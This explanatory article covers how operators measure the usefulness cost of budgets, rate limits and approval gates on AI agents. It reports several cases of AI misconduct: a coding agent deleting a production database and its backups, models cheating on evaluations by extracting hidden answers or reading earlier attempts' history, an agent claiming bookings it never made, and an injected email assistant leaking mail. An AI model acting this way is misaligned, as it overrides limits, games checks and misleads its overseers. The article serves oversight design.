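# Measuring the usefulness cost of budgets, rate limits and approval gates on AI agents

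## Budgets, rate limits and approval gates, and what they cost

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as running commands or sending messages. Operators, the people and companies that put agents to work, commonly limit them in three ways. A budget caps the total resources an agent may use on a task or in a period. A rate limit caps how many actions it may take per unit of time. An approval gate requires a person or software to approve an action before it runs. Operators use these limits to reduce the harm that can build up before someone reviews what the agent has done. The limits also hinder useful work, and operators can measure by how much.

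### Why harm builds up between reviews

There is no agreed definition of an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's guidance for companies that deploy agents, lists features that agents usually share: some independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) requires a loop in which the model acts, takes in the result and adapts its next action to it. By this second definition, a chatbot that drafts a reply to a customer and stops is not an agent, but the same model would be one if it had access to the mailbox and kept going until the customer's problem was solved.

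A person reads a chatbot's draft message before it goes out, whereas an agent sends the message itself. Someone may check the agent's work at the end of the task or the day, but by then everything it did since the last check has taken effect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say that agents' failures can do more harm than those of other AI systems partly because people have fewer chances to step in. Watching in real time is also hard. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them, and IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale.

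An agent can do serious damage too quickly for any realistic schedule of reviews to catch it. In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. By the founder's account, in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the hosting company's interface let a single call wipe a storage volume and its backups without confirmation.

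A rough upper bound on damage shows how the three limits differ. Suppose nobody checks an agent for T hours, the agent takes at most r actions an hour, and no single action does more than h of damage. If damage adds up across actions, the total before the next review is at most r × T × h. A rate limit lowers r. A budget that counts actions caps r × T, however long the agent goes unchecked. An approval gate lowers h, because the most damaging actions need permission first.

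### What each limit bounds

Operators set budgets in money, steps, tool calls or tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write and that providers usually bill for. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a design that defends agents against attacks that waste their resources, limits each run to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 2,100 seconds (35 minutes). Without a cap, an agent that keeps rerunning a failing test because a server it depends on is down might go on all night. Under these limits, it would stop no later than its 400th tool call or the 35-minute mark, whichever came first.

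*Concordat* (2026), a software library for building agents, can limit tokens, tool calls and dollars at once, and it stops the run when any of these limits is reached. An agent that hands part of its work to a second agent must also hand over part of its budget, so the two cannot use the same allowance twice. Besides saving money, budgets can provide a mechanical point at which an agent must stop, pass the problem to someone else or roll back its changes, according to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks.

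An agent can use up a day's budget in the first few minutes, so an operator who wants to limit its speed needs a rate limit. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, describes an assistant that can read and send a user's email. An attacker sends the user a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant starts searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the assistant can send one message a second and the user notices after two hours, it will have sent 7,200 messages. With a limit of ten messages an hour, it will have sent 20. OWASP lists rate limits among the measures that reduce damage without preventing the underlying fault. The agent can take fewer bad actions in each period, and operators have more time to detect them through monitoring.

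Leaking even twenty emails may be a disaster, and the PocketOS deletion took a single call, which almost any budget or rate limit would allow. Approval gates address individual actions like these. IMDA suggests requiring human approval for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. A person need not decide every case. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a version in which one set of rules first blocks dangerous actions, a second set lets low-risk actions through, and only the remaining actions go to a human.

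An approval gate's effect on usefulness depends partly on what happens while the agent waits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that, of the types of control it surveys, only approval during a run pauses the agent for a human decision. It counts fifteen commercial systems with this control, most of which ask the user to approve individual commands or calls. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud software, holds back a call awaiting approval and shows the reviewer the agent's reasons, the exact command and a preview of the change. The approval covers only that call and then expires, so the agent cannot reuse it.

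What happens after a refusal matters at least as much. A stopping gate ends the run when it refuses an action, while a retry gate lets the agent try another way. Suppose an agent tidying a shared drive tries to delete a folder of old invoices. A stopping gate leaves the drive half tidied. With a retry gate, the agent can take a few more steps to move the folder to an archive, then carry on. If the deletion was harmless, the operator loses a whole task with the stopping gate and almost nothing with the retry gate. However, retrying also gives the agent another chance to do something harmful in a way the gate does not cover.

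Operators often combine these limits because each leaves some risks uncovered. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* combines budgets for tokens, tool calls and spending with a cap on changes per time window and human approval for changes to live systems. Approval gates can miss the combined risk of decisions that are each correct. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) imagine fifty purchasing agents in one company, each with its own rate limit and permission to place orders of up to $50,000. A supplier's price jumps, all fifty agents decide to buy at once, and every order passes its check. The orders could total $2.5 million. Even if the company could later recover three quarters of that, $625,000 would remain at risk, while the company can tolerate only $250,000 of exposure in a trading day. Only a budget shared by all fifty agents would limit their combined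 orders.

### The parts of the usefulness cost

The usefulness cost of a limit is how much less value an agent delivers to its operator with the limit than the same agent would deliver on the same tasks without it. Changing the agent or the tasks at the same time can hide this loss. For example, an operator that installs an approval gate and a better model in the same week may see more finished tasks than before and wrongly conclude that the gate has no usefulness cost.

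A hypothetical company gives an agent 200 office tasks a week, such as updating customer records, answering emails and ordering supplies. Without restrictions, the agent finishes 150 of them. With an approval gate, it finishes 140. By this count, the gate reduces the agent's output by ten tasks a week and its completion rate from 75% to 70%.

The most visible loss of usefulness is in tasks the agent no longer completes, for example because a budget runs out just before the end or a stopping gate refuses a harmless command. Only acceptable successes matter here, meaning tasks the agent completes without breaking a rule the operator cares about. If the agent used to "finish" an email task by sending one customer's details to another, the company loses nothing when a gate stops this.

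Other tasks still get done, but late. An order that needs a signature on Friday evening may wait until Monday, which is serious if a customer is waiting for the part but trivial if the order is for printer paper. A count of finished tasks misses both this delay and any extra spending. An agent that meets a refusal uses tokens to work out an alternative, and a software gate may itself be a model that costs money to run for each check. Approvals also take human time, because somebody has to read each request, understand it well enough to decide, and then get back to their earlier work.

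The last part is the hardest to see because it consists of tasks that nobody gives the agent. Suppose staff at the invented company learn that supply orders now take a day to clear, and start placing some of them by hand. The agent receives 180 tasks a week instead of 200, and its logs don't show the missing 20. It finishes 135, so its completion rate is still 75%, as it was without any limit, but it finishes 15 fewer tasks a week.

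Some operators deliberately withhold tasks from their agents, which makes the loss countable. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It routes the remaining 10%, including security changes and new releases to live systems, to a person without acting on them.

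These parts come in different units. An operator who wants a single figure has to put prices on them, for instance as

cost = v × L + d × D + S + w × H,

where L is the number of acceptable successes lost (including those among tasks that nobody handed over), D the hours of delay, S the extra spending and H the hours of human time, while v, d and w are what the operator thinks one task, one hour of delay and one hour of a person's time are worth. Where staff do a withheld task themselves, the loss belongs under H and not under L, or the sum counts it twice. The prices are judgements, and two companies with identical logs can reasonably arrive at different totals. It is usually more informative to give the four quantities first and the total after them.

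The total usefulness cost can also be negative, because a check sometimes catches a mistake that would have made the agent fail its task. If an agent is about to overwrite the customer records with the wrong file, a retry gate that blocks the command may give it the chance to find the right file and succeed. The drop from 150 finished tasks to 140 in the invented company could therefore be the net result of 16 tasks that failed because of the gate and 6 that succeeded because of it. If 20 had succeeded because of it, the agent would have finished 154 tasks, a gain even without counting the harm the gate prevented. Some automated checks raise task success in tests, so an operator should not assume, before measuring, that a gate reduces it.

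### Why the cost matters for safety

A limit prevents harm only while it stays in place, and operators tend to remove limits that interfere too much with work. Staff see stalled tasks and approval requests every day, but they rarely notice the harm a limit prevented, such as a deletion that never happened. Limits are also easy to loosen. Huang and Zhou describe five permission levels in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ranging from asking the user before anything dangerous to having no gates at all.

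Approval gates can also become ineffective through overuse. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face one request after another stop checking closely what they are approving. The operator then still faces the delays and interruptions but gets little protection.

Huang and Zhou see the main difficulty of containing an agent as finding the tightest limits under which it can still accomplish its task. Finding them requires measuring how much each setting reduces the agent's usefulness. An operator who overestimates the reduction rejects a limit that would have had little effect on the agent's work, while one who underestimates it adopts a limit that staff won't tolerate for long. If the invented company chooses a strict gate that results in 40 fewer completed tasks a week and switches it off after a month, it may well suffer more harm over the year than if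 it had kept a looser gate that resulted in ten fewer.

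## Choosing the baseline and the measure of success

To measure how much a limit reduces an agent's usefulness, an operator first has to decide what to compare the limited agent with and which results to count as successes. A poor choice on either can make a loss of usefulness look like a gain.

### The same agent without the limit

The baseline agent must have the same model, tools, instructions, tasks and other limits as the limited agent, and differ only in the limit being measured. If the invented company already caps its agent's spending and wants to know how much a new approval gate reduces the agent's usefulness, it should run the agent with the cap alone and then with the cap and the gate. If the baseline had neither, the comparison would measure the combined effect of the cap and the gate.

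Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran an airline customer-service agent with and without software gates through the same code, so that only the gates differed. Before grading, they removed from the record any actions that the gates had refused. The grader replays the agent's actions in a fresh copy of the database that has no gates, so a refused action might have gone through there and distorted the score.

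An agent without the limit may do the harm the limit is meant to prevent, so it should run on a copy of the company's systems, cut off from real customers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, recommends that the agent in the test work roughly as it does in production and that every attempt start from a clean environment. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts. If the company ran the agent first without the gate and then with it on the same copy, such leftovers could help the second run, and the test would then understate how much the gate reduces the agent's usefulness.

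### Which completions count

Suppose the invented company reviews the 150 tasks its unrestricted agent finished and finds that the agent broke a rule in 10 of them. Its baseline then falls from 75% to 70%, because only 140 of the 200 tasks count as acceptable successes.

This changes the assessment of the gate. With the gate, the agent finished 140 tasks, ten fewer than without it. If all 140 are clean, the gate doesn't reduce acceptable successes. If they still include all ten violations, only 130 are acceptable, and the gate reduces acceptable successes by ten a week.

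Violations are easy to miss in a log. In the airline test, 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed left the database in the wrong state without any tool returning an error. The agent's closing message is also weak evidence, since an agent can report booking a flight when the database has no reservation. A grader therefore has to inspect what the agent changed. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, do this for Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims. An attempt passes only if the final records are right and the agent changed nothing else.

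The operator should count a run that broke a rule as a failure and keep it in the data. This choice greatly affected the results when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated the model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when METR discarded those runs, and over 270 hours when METR counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding runs left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. In a test of a limit, discarding runs would also affect the restricted and unrestricted agents unequally, because the unrestricted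 agent probably breaks more rules and would lose more of its runs.

### One trial or every trial

An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, its single-attempt success rate on that task is c/n. The average of these rates over all tasks estimates the share of tasks the agent will complete if it attempts each one once. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses this average as the expected performance of a single run. The invented company's agent normally attempts each task once, so the company needs this average to work out how many acceptable successes it loses.

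A stricter measure is the chance that all k trials of a task succeed. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, this chance is p^k. With a 75% success rate per trial, for example, it is about 42% for three trials. Anthropic recommends this measure for agents that deal with customers, who expect reliable behaviour every time. The measure also suits routine work such as issuing refunds, where an occasional unexplained failure may lead staff to check every result by hand.

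Raising the observed success rate to the power k tends to give too high an answer. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out an estimate without this bias:

all-k success on one task = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in four trials out of five and the operator wants the chance of three successes in three. There are ten ways to choose three of the five trials, and four of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 40%. Cubing 80% would give 51%.

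To estimate how often an agent succeeds in all three trials, the operator should cube each task's single-trial success rate and then average the results. An agent with an average single-trial rate of 75% might succeed every time on three quarters of its tasks and never on the rest. Its all-three rate would then be 75%, far above the 42% that comes from cubing the average.

The gap between two agents can be much larger on one of these measures than on the other. On Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues gave each model 20 trials per task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single trials and Kimi K3 in 57.4%, a gap of nine percentage points. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 trials on 47.5% of tasks and Kimi K3 on 17.6%, a gap of 30 percentage points.

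Limits can differ in the same way. Suppose an agent always succeeds at 100 tasks when it has no limits. One gate always blocks the same six tasks, and another blocks each task at random 6% of the time, as a gate that is itself an AI model might. Both reduce single-trial success to 94%. With the first gate, the agent succeeds in all five of five trials on 94% of tasks, but with the second it does so on only 73%. Staff can learn to handle the six blocked tasks themselves, but they can't predict the random failures.

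Benchmarks often also report the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. This measure is of little use for an agent that acts on live systems, because the agent's failed attempts take effect too.

### Pairing by task

Once the operator has a success rate with the limit and another without it, the difference may still be luck. The best protection is to run both versions of the agent on the same tasks and compare the results task by task. Suppose an operator does this with 100 tasks and one trial of each:

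| | Succeeds with the limit | Fails with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without the limit | 61 | 9 |
| Fails without the limit | 3 | 27 |

The agent succeeds at 70 tasks without the limit and 64 with it. With the limit, it fails nine tasks that it completed without it and completes three that it had failed, a net loss of six tasks.

An exact McNemar test, the standard test for paired results of this kind, uses only the 12 tasks on which the result changed. If the limit had no effect, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The chance of three or fewer gains in 12 would then be (1 + 12 + 66 + 220) / 4,096, or 7.3%. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.15. A limit with no effect would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven, so the operator can't rule out chance as the cause of the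 loss.

The limit may still reduce usefulness. A rough 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of almost 13 percentage points to a gain of just under one. With twice as many tasks and the same proportions (18 losses and 6 gains), the p-value would fall to about 0.02.

Pairing helps because some tasks are much harder than others. If the operator had run the unrestricted agent on one set of 100 tasks and the limited agent on a different set, the interval would have been about twice as wide, because one set might have been harder than the other.

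Running each task many times is a poor substitute for having more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of an average success rate over M tasks, with N trials of each, is

τ² / M + q / (N × M),

where τ² measures how much the true success rate varies between tasks and q measures the randomness of single trials. More trials shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 trials of each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 trials as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which would have made the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

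The same reasoning applies to the difference between two versions of an agent. An operator with several trials per task can use a paired bootstrap, which draws tasks at random from the test set, with replacement, and keeps all the trials of each task together. It calculates the difference between the two versions, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

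### Guardrails on a consumer agent

Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, used this method in September 2026 to test Fo, a personal assistant that emails, books and shops for its user. They built a simulated world of businesses and people, including a user who answers the agent's questions. They measured completion on 104 errands in this world, many of which included a setback such as a declined card or a vendor who never replies.

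Another 60 tasks are traps that measure trust. In one, the user asks the agent to email a building manager, who then asks the agent to email a moving company. The user never agreed to that, so sending the second email breaks trust. In 147 control tasks, going ahead is right, so an agent can't do well by always holding back. Each system attempted every task three times.

Fo has guardrails, software checks that can remove private details from a message or hold an email until the user approves it. The researchers tested Fo with and without them. They also tested OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, and three base models given Fo's tools and a one-sentence instruction.

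| System | Errands completed | Errands completed in all three trials | Trap runs without a violation | Control runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 50% | 38% | 59% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 57% | 75% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 40% | 72% | 94% |
| OpenClaw | 42% | 22% | 74% | 92% |
| Fo without guardrails | 70% | 63% | 88% | 93% |
| Fo | 71% | 62% | 94% | 91% |

The right baseline is Fo without guardrails. Adding the guardrails to it changed completion by +0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to +5.1. Comparing Fo only with the base models could make the guardrails appear to increase completion greatly, when nearly all of the gain comes from the rest of Fo's software, such as its instructions and its way of following up on tasks.

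Olieslagers and colleagues conclude that the guardrails did not visibly reduce completion, but they warn that this is not evidence that there was no loss. A loss of 4.3 points would mean almost nine fewer finished tasks a week for the invented company. The guardrails raised trust by 6.1 points, but this benefit is also uncertain, with an interval from −0.6 to +13.9. The researchers read every violation their graders had flagged and found five clear harms in 173 trap runs without the guardrails and none in 172 with them.

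The trap tasks also show how much raw completion rates can overstate an agent's performance. GLM 5.3 Flash met the goal in 77% of its trap runs, but did so without a violation in only 48%. For Fo, the figures were 88% and 85%.

The guardrails made the agent less useful in some ways that barely affected its success rate. In most of the messages it changed, the privacy guardrail removed something the user had asked to share, such as travel dates. The recipient sometimes lacked information they needed, but no graded result changed. Once an outsider joined an email thread, the agent could no longer reach the user's task list from that thread, so it could not log a vendor's reply in the list. As a result, it completed somewhat fewer errands.

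All five authors work at Wajo AI, the company that makes Fo and describes it on the product-launch site Product Hunt as its first consumer agent. They designed the tasks and the grading as well as the product. They took some precautions, such as declaring before the runs that the main comparison would be between Fo and the base models. However, they had not yet measured how well their AI graders agree with human graders. The simulated user also made the wrong decision 11% of the time, so they excluded 32 runs.

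The comparison with OpenClaw deserves the most caution because OpenClaw lacked some of Fo's tools, and the researchers attribute part of the gap to this. The comparison of Fo with and without guardrails is fairer, since both versions are Wajo's own, but the company has an obvious interest in finding that its guardrails reduce usefulness only a little. The researchers also call this comparison exploratory. They plan to release the simulated world and the tasks, which would let outsiders repeat the test.

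### Easy tasks and new models

A limit can only cost a success on a task where it affects what the agent does. A budget of 400 tool calls makes no difference to a task that takes 12. For a gate, Reddy and colleagues express this as

overall change in success ≈ share of tasks where the gate refuses something × average change on those tasks.

Suppose the invented company's gate refuses an action in 10% of tasks, and this causes the agent to fail half of those tasks. The overall loss is five points, or ten tasks a week. If the company tests the gate mainly on simple lookups, where it refuses an action in only 1% of tasks, the measured loss is half a point and will be too small to distinguish from noise. A test made up entirely of deletions and payments could overstate the loss by just as much. In the airline test, the gates had an effect of 12 points on the full set of 50 tasks and 30 points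 on eight tasks chosen because they were prone to violations.

Tasks that are too hard also hide the loss of usefulness. The agent failed 27 of the tasks in the table above both with and without the limit, so those tasks could not have shown a loss. A good test set therefore resembles the agent's real work and includes plenty of tasks that the agent can do only with difficulty, because these leave it less room to recover from a refusal or a tight budget.

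Anthropic suggests starting an evaluation with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, which is enough to detect the large effects typical of early development but seldom enough to detect the loss of usefulness from a limit. If a limit changes the result on six of 50 tasks, all six must change from success to failure for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

Milletarì and Kundu point out that a task's success rate depends on both the task and the agent, so it can change whenever the model does. The amount of usefulness lost to a limit can also rise or fall. A better model may attempt fewer forbidden actions and so be refused less often, but it may also take on longer tasks and run out of budget more often. A gate that suits one model can also be wrong for another. When Reddy and colleagues tried their gates on a stronger model, success rose overall but fell on three tasks where the gates had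 refused actions.

When the model changes, the operator has to run both sides of the comparison again. Suppose the invented company's next model achieves 170 acceptable successes a week without the gate and 150 with it. Comparing the 150 with the old baseline of 140 would suggest that the gate adds ten successes a week, when it now prevents 20. The company should also check whether the old tasks have become too easy. Anthropic's guide recommends keeping such tasks to detect any decline in performance, but the company will need harder ones to measure how much the gate reduces the new model's successes.

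## Measuring the cost of a spending or step budget

A budget is the easiest limit to measure, because an operator can make a first estimate of any cap's effect on usefulness from a log of what each unrestricted run used. The operator can count the logged successes that would have fit within the cap, or run the agent again with the cap in force. Counting from the log takes very little work, but it can mislead when the agent knows about its budget and behaves differently because of it.

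### Recounting finished runs

To recount, the operator takes finished runs of an agent without a budget and keeps only the successes that would have fitted under the cap:

estimated success rate at cap B = acceptable successes that used B or less / all tasks.

Suppose the invented company considers a cap of $2 per task. Without the cap, the agent has 140 acceptable successes in 200 tasks, but 12 of them cost more than $2. That leaves 128 under the cap, so the estimated success rate would fall from 70% to 64%.

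The same log gives an estimate for every other cap, and plotting these estimates gives a success-against-budget curve. The log also shows how much money each cap would save, since a run that used $5 would have used only $2 if the cap had stopped it there. The invented company's figures for a week might look like this:

| Cap per task | Runs stopped | Acceptable successes | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
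| None | 0 | 140 | $260 |
| $4 | 14 | 136 | $212 |
| $2 | 30 | 128 | $170 |
| $1 | 60 | 112 | $127 |
| $0.50 | 110 | 70 | $85 |

A $4 cap loses four successes and saves $48, or $12 for each success lost. Tightening it to $2 loses eight more successes and saves another $42, or about $5 each. If a finished task is worth $10 to the company, the $4 cap saves more than the lost tasks are worth, even without counting any harm prevented, but tightening it to $2 does not.

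If the company instead gave the agent a weekly budget of $212 with no cap per task, it would save the same $48, but the money would run out with about 18% of the week's work left. The company would lose roughly 26 successes rather than four, many of them on cheap tasks that arrived late. To recount successes under a weekly budget, the operator therefore has to go through the tasks in the order they arrived.

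The number of runs a cap stops is a poor measure of how much it reduces an agent's usefulness. The $2 cap stops 30 runs, but 18 of them would have failed anyway. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. The report comes from nine government bodies that test AI, including Singapore's and Britain's AI institutes. In one part of the exercise, two unnamed models attempted hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, Intercode and the much harder Cybench, with limits of 2.5 million or 5 million tokens. The token limit ended about 81% of Model E's failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the limit barely improved its success rate. Model F usually abandoned its attempts long before the limit.

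Seah and colleagues then simulated limits from 10,000 to 5 million tokens and counted the successes under each. On Intercode, Model F solved over half of the puzzles with just 125,000 tokens, and gains for both models slowed markedly after 150,000. On both benchmarks, the models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens. In the standard set-up, failed attempts averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28. When failures run much longer than successes, a cap can save a lot of money while stopping few successes.

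Recounting can't show what would have happened above the limit a run already had. If a 2.5-million-token limit stopped a run, it still counts as a failure in a recount at 4 million, even though it might have succeeded with more tokens. Seah and colleagues pooled runs from both limits, which tends to flatten their curve above 2.5 million. The separate results at the two limits are better evidence that Model E gained little on Cybench from the extra tokens.

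The recount also has to include everything the budget covers. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of cybersecurity agents, plots its curves for one benchmark twice, once for model tokens alone and once with the price of paid tools such as web search added. An operator that caps the whole bill but logs only tokens will overestimate how many successes fit under the cap.

Comparing a run's total spending with the cap can overstate the number of lost tasks, even when the total is accurate. An agent might complete an order correctly for $1.80 and then spend another 40 cents checking it. A $2 cap would leave the correct order in place, but the recount treats the task as lost because the total is $2.20. If the operator keeps snapshots, grading the state of the system when the run reached the cap would fix this. Snapshots would also show cases where the cap would stop an agent after it issued a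 refund but before it updated the customer's record, which someone would then have to take time to correct.

### Running the agent under the cap

If the agent doesn't know about a cap, the cap has no effect until it stops the run. Recounting and live testing should then give the same answer, apart from chance, provided that a stopped run really is a failure.

An agent that knows its budget can change its behaviour from the first step. It may economise, for instance by combining several lookups in one call, so some tasks that used to exceed the cap now fit under it. It may also rush and fail tasks it could have finished well within the cap. Suppose the invented company tells its agent about the $2 cap. The recount gives 64% however the agent responds. If the agent economises well enough to finish nine of the 12 expensive tasks, it achieves 137 acceptable successes, or 68.5%. If it also skips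 its final checks and gets 15 of the cheaper tasks wrong as a result, it achieves only 122, or 61%.

A live test should therefore give the agent the same information about its budget as it will have in real use, and handle the end of the budget the same way. The disadvantage is that the agent's results also vary by chance between the two sets of runs. In the recount, all 12 changed results are losses from the cap, and a rough 95% interval for the loss is 3.5 to 10 percentage points. In a live test with the same net loss, 20 tasks might change from success to failure and eight from failure to success, which would widen the interval to about 1 to 11 points.

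In a live comparison reported in *Beyond Success Rate*, DeepSeek V4 Flash did 0.9 points better with a cap of $4.20 a task than with one of $2.10, but the interval ran from −4.9 to +6.9 points. The result is compatible with no effect and with a gain that many operators would pay for. Since live tests are expensive and imprecise, it makes sense to recount first to find the caps at which the curve begins to bend, then test only two or three of these live.

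In *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs*, Dragic, Rio and Ifrah (2026) ran live tests at five caps, from 10 to 50 tool calls. Their agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, answers questions about a fictional bicycle factory by searching its documents and data tables. It received its budget at the start and a warning once it had used about 80% of it. On a set of 258 questions, accuracy was 63.6% with a cap of 10 calls, rose sharply up to a cap of 30 and then levelled off. Between caps of 10 and 30, the number of questions on which the agent ran out of calls fell from 118 to 11 on this set, and from 62 to 3 on a smaller set of 148.

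The agent needed about 13 turns on average when the cap rarely stopped it, but a cap of 20 was still too low for the best results. Dragic and colleagues stopped seeing gains at a cap more than twice the average. An operator that sets the cap a little above average use will stop many runs that need more turns.

Their figures also show why the handling of the cut-off matters. With a cap of 10 calls, the agent ran out on 118 questions and answered the other 140 before it ran out. Even if all 140 answers were right, they would account for only 54% accuracy, so the remaining nine or more percentage points must have come from questions on which the agent ran out of calls and had to answer with what it had found. Scoring all of those questions as failures would have missed these points. Forcing an early answer is harmless in a test like this, but an agent that must decide on a refund before it has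 finished checking the claim could do damage.

Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EpiBench*, found a similar curve with caps of 5, 10 and 15 steps per question. Their agents answer series of linked questions about scientific papers, and a series counts as a success only if every answer is right. Success rose for all the models tested when the cap went from 5 to 10 steps, but hardly at all from 10 to 15. Failures caused by the step limit dropped sharply between 5 and 10 steps, so most of the remaining failures had other causes, such as misreading a figure. With 10 steps, the best model completed about 40% of the series, compared with 85% for two experts with doctorates. The difficulty of the tasks may therefore hide some of the usefulness lost to a cap, since a stronger model might well use the extra steps.

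### Switching off the cut-off

In *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026), a larger budget helped some agents a great deal. Each agent received millions of similar items, such as product listings or documents, and had to process them all within ten hours and 5 million tokens. Tokens were weighted roughly by price, so an output token counted double and a cached input token counted a tenth. Putting every item through the model would have far exceeded the token budget, so the agent had to build something that used fewer tokens, such as a program or a small trained model.

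Ten AI models each did three of these jobs twice, for a total of 60 runs. The budget stopped 21 runs, eight of them before the agent had delivered the required output file. The agents knew the rules and could check their remaining budget at any time. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it had to monitor the budget, then launched a script that labelled thousands of examples one call after another. The budget ran out soon afterwards.

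Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 runs with the same stated budget but without the cut-off. In detecting machine-written text, scored so that 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Claude Opus 5's average rose from 0.713 to 0.929 and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.5 to 0.8. But when GPT-5.6 Sol judged how well products matched customers' searches, its score rose by only 0.074 and remained at about half of what the model achieves when it judges each product separately. Of all 60 runs, 48 had originally scored clearly below what the same model achieves item by item, and 47 still did after the 21 new runs replaced the old ones.

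The large gains probably include some luck. The researchers repeated only the runs that had hit the cap, and some of these may have gone badly by chance. A second attempt at those would tend to go better even with the cut-off in place. Repeating the same runs with and without the cut-off would separate the two effects. The test also does not measure any loss caused by telling the agents about the budget, because they still knew about it in the repeated runs.

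An operator can have the agent save usable work as it goes, which reduces the loss from a cut-off without raising the cap. In this test, 13 of the 21 stopped runs had an output file that the researchers could score. A missing file scored no higher than uninformative answers would have.

### Whether agents can manage a budget

Caps affect an agent less if it can plan around them. An older model showed little sign of this when Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave it hard questions to research on the web. They capped searches and page visits separately, and in some runs showed the agent a running count of what it had used and had left. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro were:

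| Cap on each tool | Running count | Average searches | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.87 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 13.77 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 14.24 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 8.48 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

Without the running count, the agent made almost the same number of searches with a cap of 30 as with a cap of 100. It usually stopped with most of its allowance unused, because it thought it had found an answer or was stuck. With the running count, it was as accurate with 10 searches as it had been with 100.

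The running count also helped under the loose cap, where it raised accuracy to 14.6%. A fair comparison therefore gives both agents the count. On that basis, the tight cap of 10 still lowers accuracy by 1.8 points, even when the agent can see its budget. This loss is uncertain, since accuracy at the loose cap varied by about 1.2 points either way over three repetitions.

Planning also requires an agent to know roughly how much more a task will take. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models on box-pushing puzzles, web research, software repairs and simulated warehouse management. They recorded each model's runs, then replayed them to that model. At every turn of the replay, the model had to give a range for the resources it still needed or declare the task impossible.

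In all four settings, all five models underestimated what remained more often than they overestimated it. In software repair, the models' ranges contained the true figure between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. Being good at the task did little to improve these estimates. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most repairs, 71.9%, but its ranges contained the true figure only 30.3% of the time. The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, their predictions that the task was feasible were still above 70% after they had used 60% of the budget.

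These forecasts can still be useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping a run when the model declares the task impossible would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The invented company would complete three to eight fewer tasks a week. An operator mainly trying to save money could compare this rule with a fixed cap on the same runs. A fixed cap is better suited to preventing harm in one respect, because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

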